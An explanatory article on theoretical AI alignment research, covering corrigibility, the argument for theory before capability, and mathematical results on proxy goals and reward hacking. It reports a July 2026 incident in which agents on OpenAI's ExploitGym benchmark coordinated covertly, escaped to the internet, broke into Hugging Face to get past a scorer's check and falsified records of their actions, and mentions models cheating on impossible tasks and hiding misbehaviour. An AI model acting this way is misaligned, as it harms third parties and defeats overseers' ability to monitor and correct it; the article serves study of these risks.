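# Theoretical research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers want

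## What it means for an AI system to pursue the goals its designers want

An AI system pursues the goals its designers want when it does what they mean, including the things they would never think to write down. Researchers call such a system aligned, and they call the study of how to build such systems AI alignment. The intended goal is what the designers want. Value specification is the work of stating that goal, or a procedure for finding it, in a form a machine can use. Goal pursuit means that a system reliably acts towards the goal it has, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Much alignment research involves training and testing real models. A smaller part is theoretical and tries to establish, through definitions and proofs, what a correct statement of a goal would look like and what kind of system would act on it.

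For decades the examples in this field were mostly hypothetical, but since the summer of 2026 there has been a real one that is extensively documented.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use tools over many steps) has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions prohibited any other route. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet.

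OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) outlines what happened instead. Agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, reached the open internet from there, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a longer technical report OpenAI published the same month, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

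The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Most were so long that the three had to rely heavily on AI models to search them. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had looked for a way around their task because it had no solution. OpenAI counts 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among them.

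The two organisations differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that, within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already have submitted a correct one for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark and inferred from it that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get past that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

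METR had AI models tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The tags could overlap, and 97 agents showed interest in the scorer, while 89 showed interest in solutions or in other agents' records. When agents were sorted by main motive, roughly 60% fell in the first group and 30% in the second. METR did not check these classifications carefully and says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so the ranking is uncertain. OpenAI's shorter account also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they assumed about the scorer. On either account, the agents were working for a passing score, while OpenAI wanted a measurement of skill. The score was a proxy goal, which is a measured goal that stands in for the intended one and can differ from it.

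### Stating the goal, pursuing it, and staying correctable

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wrote a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They had far more capable systems in mind than those of 2026, but the agenda separates three questions that apply to any of them:

- How can designers state a beneficial goal formally?
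- How can they build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has?
- Given that early versions will contain mistakes, how can they build an agent that helps its programmers to fix it?

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to be corrected or shut down without resisting or manipulating its operators. Researchers argue that designers cannot assume a system will have this property. An agent will generally achieve less of its current goal if somebody changes that goal, so by default it has an incentive to prevent the change.

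Their example of a badly stated goal is a very capable system told to cure cancer. It steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps people as test subjects. The intended goal was to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but knowing what counts as bad requires a great deal of shared human knowledge that nobody wrote down. The system causes these harms because it pursues its stated goal so well, and a more reliable agent would cause them more reliably.

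The evolved oscillator is harder to assign to just one of the three questions. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described using a genetic algorithm, a search program that varies candidate designs and keeps those that score best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit with a repeating signal. It arrived at a design that used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein discuss the case under reliable pursuit. The search could not have found this trick on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, so good behaviour in a test setting is weak evidence about behaviour in the world. One could just as well call it a failure of value specification, since the score rewarded an oscillating output and the circuit produced one. The task was specified well enough for the conditions the engineers had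 pictured, but too loosely for those in which the search ran. The agenda returns to the oscillator in its discussion of limits on what a system may do, where the problem is how to tell a system to use only its own hardware and also rule out using its motherboard as a radio. A designer has to get all three questions right together, and a single accident can involve failures on more than one.

The example of contraception shows that people can understand the process that made them without adopting its goal. They have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, yet they go on using contraceptives without any sense of having made a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein therefore argue that designers cannot rely on the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent system will simply understand what people meant. They must deliberately build it to pursue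 the intended goal as well as to work out what that goal is. The analogy is loose, because a developer can inspect and retrain a system, while evolution cannot do this with its products.

The July incident is a closer case. METR found that agents often recorded in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and it saw none conclude that the attack was part of it, so ignorance of what OpenAI wanted was not the problem. One agent declined to take part because the attack was out of scope. Another noted the same thing but carried on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

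The instructions didn't quite misstate the goal either, since they named the permitted vulnerability. The scorer was looser and checked only the flag. This is a difficulty for the agenda's scheme, which assumes that the agent is "given" one goal. In a present-day system, the instruction, the score, and whatever tendencies training has left behind could each count as that goal.

The incident provides less evidence about correctability. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' own actions, though the cases METR saw were small tests, and the stated purpose of the falsification was to fool the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. But OpenAI did not notice the activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had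 ended. It then took the research model out of use. Nobody had tried to redirect the agents during the attack, so we don't know how they would have responded.

### Utility function, reward function, policy

Theoretical work on these questions leans on three terms that are easy to run together.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, an ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* given *a* and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. Suppose the cancer system has two plans: an ordinary trial with a 60% chance of finding a cure, and one with kidnapped subjects and a 90% chance. If U is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, the plans score 0.6 and 0.9, and the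 agent chooses the kidnapping. If U also subtracts 10 for a kidnapping, the second plan scores −9.1 and the agent runs the ordinary trial, but it is hard for designers to know which terms to include.

A reward function scores a learning system's actions during training. It can depend only on what the training set-up can register, such as a passed test or a person's rating, whereas a utility function can refer to anything in the world.

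A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do next based on what it has observed so far, usually by giving a probability to each possible action. When developers release a model, they release a policy. Theorists use utility functions as an idealisation. Developers do not write one into a language model, and researchers disagree about how well the idea describes a trained network.

Developers train current models in two broad stages. First, they feed text to a network with a very large number of adjustable values, and adjust those values so that the network gives a higher probability to the word or word-fragment that actually comes next. This produces a system with wide knowledge and no particular task. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the values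 to make whatever behaviour scored highly more likely. While investigating the incident, OpenAI found a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, reached the original and copied it exactly. Training rewarded this behaviour and so reinforced it. OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack. It suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that this reinforcement contributed to what happened. The learned goal, which is the goal a trained system actually pursues, may differ from both the reward function and the intended goal.

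### What makes a proposal theoretical

A proposal counts as theoretical here if it produces a definition, a theorem, an algorithm or an impossibility result. Soares and Fallenstein cite examples of each. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a universal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by how well it learns about an outside environment and collects reward there. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000 for inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma without being open to exploitation. In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable procedure can approximate a certain attractive way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Such a negative result is useful because researchers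 learn from it that they must give up one of their requirements.

Experiments on existing models can reveal things that no theorem would. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its consumer product. But this result is about particular models in a particular test. A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems that do not exist yet, though real systems may never meet those assumptions.

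Capability work, research that makes systems able to do more whatever goals they pursue, is harder to separate from alignment research. Soares and Fallenstein try to choose topics that help with aligned systems in particular. They leave out program verification, which they consider crucial for reliable software, mainly because plenty of people already study it. They concede that an account of ideal decision-making, or of reasoning about mathematical facts one has not had time to work out, might help anyone build an intelligent machine. But they argue that it would help much more with building an aligned one, since without it designers would have to judge their systems by intuition. They offer no measurements to support this comparison.

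### Origins

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the warning its modern form in a 1960 *Science* article. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Wiener was already linking how people state a goal to whether they can correct it, since they must get the goal right at the start if they may not be able to change it later.

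Few people studied the idea full-time before Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the institute that later became MIRI. Through the 2000s he argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would not share human values unless somebody built them in, and that those values are too complex to capture in any short statement. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Soares and Fallenstein's agenda draws on throughout.

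MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced the agenda "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" on 23 December 2014. Six supporting papers accompanied it, on corrigibility, decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about smarter successors, world-models and value learning. By July 2016 MIRI had renamed the agenda to distinguish it from a second one, on machine-learning systems, that it planned to pursue in parallel. The agenda appeared in a Springer anthology in 2017 under its present title, which omits the word "superintelligence". It still states that, where mistakes can put lives at risk, certain theoretical insights have to come before the application.

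## The argument that theory should come before more capable systems

The theory-first claim is that researchers should have certain theoretical results in hand before anyone builds more capable AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein never number the steps of their case for it, but the case comes down to five premises:

1. Tests cannot justify confidence in a system whose failure could be irreversible.
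2. Justified confidence needs a formal account of the problem and of why the system solves it.
3. Researchers can work out part of that account before the systems exist.
4. Capability work will not produce the account by default.
5. Developers cannot safely leave the account to the AI systems themselves.

If tests are not enough and a formal account is necessary, developers need that account before they build a system whose mistakes nobody could undo. The remaining premises are that people can start on it now, and that neither ordinary AI research nor AI systems themselves will produce it.

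Soares and Fallenstein were writing about smarter-than-human systems, which they said might be ten or a hundred years away. The argument therefore concerns the first system whose failure people could not reverse. It applies to the next model a company trains only to the extent that this model might be that system.

### Chess before Shannon, rockets before Newton

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess. He argued that it could not be the same kind of machine as Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but in chess neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply is determined in this way. Poe concluded that no mechanism could play chess.

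In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play perfect chess. All possible games form a tree whose branches are legal moves and whose tips are wins, draws and losses. Working backwards from the tips, the machine gives each earlier position the highest value White can reach if it is White's move, or the lowest value Black can reach if it is Black's. The tree is too large for any machine to do this in full, but a practical program can look a few moves ahead and estimate the values there, for instance by counting pieces. Its designer can say what it is estimating, which is the value that the full calculation would give. Soares and Fallenstein argue that before Shannon's idea, it would have been hard to justify confidence in any chess-playing shortcut, and they want a similar foundation for general intelligence.

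However, people can also come to trust a chess program by watching it play thousands of games, since losing a game does no harm. Shannon's account explains why the program should work, but a player doesn't need that explanation. Lacking an explanation is a reason to wait only when a single failure can't be recovered from, so the chess analogy depends on the premise about irreversible failure.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018, is set in a world where engineers build aircraft but nobody understands how bodies move through space. Alfonso, a sceptic, expects pilots to point a craft at the Moon and steer as they go. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, replies that nobody can describe any path that ends at the Moon. Her institute studies an ideal cannon on a perfectly round, airless Earth and asks how fast a cannonball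 must leave it to circle the planet for ever. Beth agrees with Alfonso that no one will fire a real spacecraft from a cannon, but she argues that anybody who knew how to land a rocket on the Moon could easily solve the cannon problem, so it is alarming that nobody can.

The same reasoning explains why MIRI worked on problems that look remote from any actual AI system. Beth also defends simplified problems because people's mistakes about them can be shown in public. If she explains why a rocket built from a designer's large flowchart of gears and rudders may miss the Moon, he can always answer that his rocket won't do that. When two people disagree about an ideal cannonball, one of them can show the other the mistake. She hopes a theorem about a rocket in a vacuum would raise the chance of reaching the Moon from about zero to something above zero, though she doesn't promise certainty.

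Some of the dialogue's force comes from hindsight. Readers know that the mathematics Beth is looking for is calculus and that it did take people to the Moon, but nobody knows whether MIRI's problems are as important. Beth concedes that the cannon problem may not matter, and she calls the rocket alignment problem the most urgent because it will probably take the longest to solve. But engineers who miss the Moon can launch another rocket, so the comparison leaves out the irreversible failure on which the theory-first argument depends. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, doubts that comparisons with fields such as rocket science suit machine learning at all, and proposes child-rearing as an important analogue of training. Beth's "about zero" is also an empirical claim, and at the level of ability AI systems have had so far, developers who try to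 get a certain behaviour from a model often get roughly that behaviour.

### Developers who steer as they go

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, makes the best-documented case for Alfonso's approach in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026. In early 2025 he was so worried by deception and cheating in models fresh from heavy reinforcement learning that he wrote an internal memo, which he now thinks aged badly. His main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI model puts another into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave, while a third model judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one class of failure, in which a model acting as an agent turns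 against the people it works for, to essentially zero. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, but he expects progress toward an automated alignment researcher to come in small steps, so that developers can adjust their safeguards at each one.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further, arguing that developers can fail at alignment many times and still be all right. He does not expect any one new model to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, because new models require a lot of capital, improve rather slowly during training, and have so far arrived in a smooth sequence. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, written in late 2025, he adds that each aligned model can help people supervise the next. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough.

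These arguments challenge the premise that tests cannot justify confidence, because a long run of small corrections is a kind of test. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* answers that a project can offer only one chance even if each of its many parts allows several. Its main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929 with the lessons of the First World War in mind. France had many chances to win skirmishes as the German invasion of 1940 proceeded battalion by battalion, but the Germans moved through the Ardennes faster than the French command had calculated, and France could not go back and extend the forts. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes the point more generally. It argues that even if failures shift smoothly from the kind an observer can learn from to the kind that kills the observer, the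 observer still has to generalise from the first kind to the second.

NASA's Viking 1 lander illustrates a more specific danger, that a mistake can disable the means of correcting it. Its engineers expected to have to correct mistakes after landing, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no more corrections. In AI development, the equivalent of the antenna is whatever lets people notice a fault and retrain the system. Leike concedes that at present this depends on people being able to read and understand what models do. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" and says that aligning systems whose actions people can no longer follow remains unsolved.

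Correcting a model may also teach it to hide its misbehaviour. Paul Christiano co-invented the method of training on human feedback behind ChatGPT and now leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In the 2026 lectures published by Christiano and Wiblin, he argues that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A developer who keeps removing the misbehaviour it can see will end up with a model that looks well behaved whether or not it is. Leike offers some contrary evidence from Anthropic, which found that a set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests. After Anthropic removed the data, the model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that such awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, though he says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

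An irreversible failure could happen even if AI systems improve gradually. Leike reports that Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. A misaligned model in that position could steer the training of its successor towards its own goals, and the developer might not notice until several generations later.

Smooth progress therefore does not show that developers will always get another try. But none of these historical cases shows where the point of no return lies for AI, or that developers will reach it unprepared. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 fits both views, since the company could withdraw the model after the attack on Hugging Face but had not noticed the attack while it was happening. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models in spring 2026 were also better aligned on several measures, but the improvement was too small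 for the rising stakes.

### Engineering without a theory

Even if tests alone are not enough, it might still be possible to gain justified confidence without a formal account, because engineers have often built things first and explained them later. Soares and Fallenstein accept this about technology in general. Submarines are one example, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that early submarines often flooded, crashed or exploded, that the field matured partly through these accidents, and that modern military submarines rarely implode.

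AI itself is an even closer case. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that deep learning has advanced mainly by pursuing reliable performance rather than clear concepts or scientific understanding. Researchers know some regularities, such as that more computing power tends to improve results, but these usually hold only in settings close to those where researchers observed them. The law of gravity, by contrast, applies both at the Earth's surface and to the Moon's orbit. This difference is important to the theory-first argument because developers want to know how a system will behave once it is more capable than anything they have tested, and they cannot learn this from a regularity that fails outside familiar settings.

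Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from the history of engineering with the example of a submersible whose operator had instruments but no theory to interpret their readings. OceanGate took paying passengers down to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a craft with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said the hull would fail, the company said its acoustic sensors and strain gauges would give warning. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. The craft made several more deep dives without trouble before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with a mature theory of such hulls, the company might have known which readings meant danger. AI developers likewise collect measurements of their models, but nobody has a theory for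 identifying which measurements foreshadow a change of behaviour in a more capable system.

OceanGate's director of marine operations had warned in 2018 that repeated pressure could damage the hull and that monitoring would not be enough, and the company fired him. So some people knew enough to stop, and better theory would have been of little use to managers who ignored them. The case still supports a modest version of the premise, that measurements are more useful to people who have a theory for interpreting them.

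Theory might still not be sufficient. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, gathered in the feed lines over eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. *Irretrievability* stresses that the engineers knew all the relevant physics, and that mathematically valid statistics can give no solid guarantee for a space probe because conditions in use differ from conditions in testing. The same reasoning counts against the hope that a theory of alignment will provide a guarantee for a real AI system. The premise is easiest to defend as a claim that developers would do much worse without a formal account, and Beth says nearly the same of her rocket.

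### Theory for machines that do not exist

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI in 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. He doubted, among other things, whether work done so early could apply to systems whose design nobody knew. The institute was thinking about agents that act on goals of their own. Karnofsky thought advanced AI might well be a tool that works out answers and shows them to a person, which would make much of a theory about agents' goals irrelevant.

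Soares and Fallenstein limit their claim, which answers part of this. They divide a formal account into two parts: understanding exactly which problem the system is to solve, and understanding why a particular practical system solves it. They say the second part has to wait until people develop practical smarter-than-human systems. Only the first part can be worked out in advance, and for it they try to choose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. In chess, for example, Shannon's tree would have correctly described the problem whatever machine later played the game.

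Events since then have partly supported each side. Language models were at first close to Karnofsky's tools, since they answered questions and took no actions. Companies then turned them into agents because agents are useful, and this brought back many of the questions in MIRI's agenda. But the agenda describes an agent that receives a goal and reasons towards it, and a trained network fits that description only loosely, so a theory that is right about ideal agents may not apply to actual systems.

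The objection has also weakened over time. In 2016 Christiano published a guess that advanced AI would come from large neural networks with memory and attention, trained further by some form of reinforcement learning. He now considers this a good description of AI in 2026, and he suspects that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will, if anything, be smaller than those of the last ten years. If so, theorists can now study existing networks and expect at least some of their results to carry over to later systems. Christiano also thinks that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding of real networks relative to inventing new methods.

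### Models that already understand human values

Soares and Fallenstein think the lack of theory may matter because ordinary capability work may not supply it. Developers may be able to build a powerful system out of shortcuts they do not understand, and once it works they have little reason to find out why. The history Nguyen tells supports this point, since companies built very capable models without being able to explain why they worked.

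The better objection is that capability work produced another way for AI systems to understand human values. According to Transformer, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could ever get an AI system to do this. Systems of that period learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, which gave them no way to learn such values. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of them. Garriga-Alonso says that models now come out of this first stage of training with a fairly innate understanding of what people value. Developers rely on that understanding. Anthropic, for example, guides Claude with written principles, and words like "harmless" are useful there only if the model already knows roughly what they mean.

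In Garriga-Alonso's favourite evidence, a simulated trading agent received a tip about a coming merger, and colleagues told it that the firm was counting on it. The agent sometimes bought the shares illegally in the standard set-up, but almost never did when the instructions strongly discouraged this. He concludes that the model had been trying to work out what its employer wanted, and behaved well once the instructions made that clear.

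Understanding a goal does not mean adopting it, however, as the example of contraception shows. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth treated the two separately. He first asked whether a powerful enough learner would acquire a concept of human values, and he put the chance that deep learning would lead to aligned AI by default at only about 10%.

The best evidence that present models can understand human values without acting on them comes from the optimists' own writing. Garriga-Alonso says that a model that cheats on a task knows it is doing wrong. He finds this reassuring because a developer can ask the model and get an honest answer, but it also means that the model's knowledge of right and wrong did not stop it from cheating. A commenter on his post cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible tasks even when instructed to report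 that they were impossible. Leike remarks in a footnote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. If that is right, a model that understands human values could behave well or badly, depending on its later training.

This reply does not fully meet a stronger form of the objection, which concerns models' motivations as well as their knowledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that models inherit humanlike motivations from their training text. The comparison with evolution is weaker here, because our ancestors were never trained on descriptions of what natural selection was selecting for. In Garriga-Alonso's view, the first stage of training leaves a model close to good conduct, and a little more training brings it the rest of the way. The disagreement is then about what happens as reinforcement learning becomes more intensive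 and rewards success at long tasks. Leike's audits suggest that in 2025 developers could keep models close to good conduct while increasing reinforcement learning. The July incident, in which agents noted that an attack was out of scope and joined it anyway, suggests that developers cannot yet do so reliably.

Pretrained models have helped designers more with specifying values than with getting a system to pursue them. Designers may no longer need to list everything that "cure cancer without doing anything bad" rules out, because they can refer to a concept the model already has. But they still have no theory of when the model will act on that concept, and to that extent the premise that capability work will not supply the theory still holds.

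### Leaving the problem to the machines

The last alternative to developing the theory first is to have AI systems develop it. Soares and Fallenstein are willing to delegate much of the work. An automated engineer with poor vision could safely improve computer vision, since seeing better would help it with nearly any goal. But they object to delegating the problem of making a system correctable, because a system with an incentive to deceive its operators would still have that incentive while working on this problem. They also doubt that people can delegate a question they have not yet made precise. Without probability theory, for example, a person could not ask a machine for better approximations to ideal reasoning, only for good ways to change one's mind, and would have no standard for judging the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued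 in the Book*, that people cannot tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right.

Leike's hopes depend on this premise being false. He wants a system about as good as people at alignment research, whose work people could still read and check. Whether such systems produce trustworthy results is an empirical question. Even Soares and Fallenstein would let early smarter-than-human systems take over much of the remaining work if people could trust their research enough, but they claim that a minimum of theory has to come first.

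### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept some of these premises can draw different conclusions. They may think that nobody should build anything more capable until the theory exists, that society should favour safety theory over capability work, or that some researchers should pursue theory as a backup while everyone else carries on. The table shows how much of the argument each conclusion depends on.

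| Premise | Halt until the theory exists | Favour safety theory | Pursue theory as a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot justify confidence where failure could be irreversible | Needed | Needed as a serious risk | Needed as a possibility |
| Justified confidence needs a formal account | Needed | Enough that theory would help | Enough that theory would help if other methods fail |
| People can work out part of the account in advance | Needed if the halt is ever to end | Needed | Needed |
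| Capability work will not produce it by default | Needed | Needed as a likelihood | Needed as a possibility |
| Developers cannot leave it to AI systems | Needed | Enough that an early start helps | Enough that AI help may come too late |

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the first conclusion. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, the central claim of their book covers any group anywhere that builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and they want nobody to try. Their position doesn't depend on optimism about theory. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. The five premises are not enough to justify a halt, because its advocates must also show that governments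 could enforce it and that its benefits would outweigh the good that more capable systems might have done in the meantime.

Halting work on more capable systems until the formal account is complete is also hard to reconcile with the 2014 agenda. If half of that account must wait for practical designs, the halt can never end. Its supporters would have to lift it on the basis of the first half alone, or allow people to develop designs in detail without running them at full scale.

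The intermediate conclusion applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development. He argues that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, because the order in which they arrive can matter more than when they arrive. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar argument when they warn that powerful systems may appear long before the tools for using them safely, and that far more effort goes into the systems than the tools. Someone can accept this and still think that iteration will probably work. But the policy depends on telling the two kinds of research apart, and Soares and Fallenstein concede in their agenda that a theory of good reasoning might also help people build capable machines.

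Christiano defends the most modest conclusion. In 2026 he guessed that there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that the methods reach a point where they cannot work however much more effort people put into them. He sorts most current research into three groups and describes how each could get there:

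- Researchers who try to shape what models learn from training may find that every sufficiently capable model ends up pursuing whatever behaviour training rewards, whichever way they arrange the details.
- Those who monitor and restrain models may find that people cannot recognise a malicious action even when an untrusted adviser points it out.
- Better detection may reveal that a model is misaligned when nobody has a remedy.

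Christiano says the figure happens to be close to his probability that AI systems will take over, but the two could differ. Sound methods might not prevent a takeover if developers apply them too carelessly, and if the methods fail, somebody might still find others in time. His own centre is working on one such alternative, which tries to predict a network's behaviour by explaining how it computes. He nevertheless thinks that the large majority of alignment work should go into the scientific understanding of AI systems, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods. On this view, theory is worth pursuing if it has some chance of working where everything else has failed, even if it is neither indispensable nor likely to succeed.

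Someone can treat theory as a backup and still want AI development to slow down. In the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin present the current fixes as promising but partial, and Christiano says that developers should probably slow down immediately because nobody can yet rely on any of those fixes. That reason would hold even if no theory of alignment ever arrived.

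## What happens when a stated goal leaves something out

People who argue for putting theory first assume that leaving something out of a stated goal can do great harm once a system is capable enough. Several researchers have stated this assumption mathematically, which makes it easier to see what the harm depends on.

Suppose the function U gives each outcome its true value to the designers, but a system optimises a different function, Ũ, called a proxy goal. The important question is how U changes as the system finds outcomes with higher and higher Ũ. People often answer with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective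 and improve their ratings.

The law concerns optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a search pushes for a high proxy score. A little optimisation helps because Ũ and U often rise together among the options a weak search finds. A stronger search reaches unusual options that score very well on Ũ but not on U, a result researchers call reward hacking. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues review, the true and proxy rewards rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising.

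### Twelve units and three goods

Suppose a system has 12 units of some resource to split between three goods. The true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, but the proxy counts only the first two. A logarithm grows more slowly as the amount increases and falls without limit as the amount approaches zero, so an extra unit of a good adds the most value when that good is scarce.

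| Split | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| (5.9, 5.9, 0.2) | 3.55 | 1.94 |

Anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. True value peaks at the equal split and has fallen back to its starting level by the time about 1.07 units of the third good are left. In the last step, the proxy gains 0.14 while true value loses 1.47.

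*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this problem. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and true value increases with each of them. The attributes all draw on the same resources, so increasing one always leaves less for the others. The person gives a robot a proxy that increases with each of only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then raises the proxy to its maximum, or without limit if it has none.

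Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from that attribute and use it to increase a named one. This need not be bad, since the lowest level may be perfectly tolerable. Their main theorem adds two conditions under which it is bad:

- For every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
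- At least one unnamed attribute can fall low enough.

If the first condition holds and the unnamed attribute can fall far enough, a robot optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually drive true value down to or below any given level, however low. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to a tolerable level.

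The usual reason the first condition holds is diminishing returns, where each further unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less value than the last. The three goods follow this pattern, and they also show why the second condition matters. If a rule guaranteed at least 2 units of the third good, the robot would stop at (5, 5, 2), where true value is 3.91, still above its starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. True value rises at first and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

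They also prove that other arrangements avoid the loss. If the robot holds every unnamed attribute fixed, a suitable proxy rises only when true value does, but it is hard to make a robot protect a long list of things nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person can keep changing the proxy. This works if the robot wastes nothing and the person always names the attributes where another unit of resource would add the most value. In the example with three goods, the person would name the first two when the amounts are (2, 2, 8) and stop the robot at (4, 4, 4). The person must know which attributes to name at each moment, and the robot must move slowly enough for the person to react and must not resist the change. Research on systems that stay uncertain about their goal and keep learning it from people builds on this idea.

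### Proxies that never mislead

A more cautious designer might look for a proxy that cannot mislead at any stage of optimisation. Skalse and colleagues define this property by comparing policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under two reward functions. The functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

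J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

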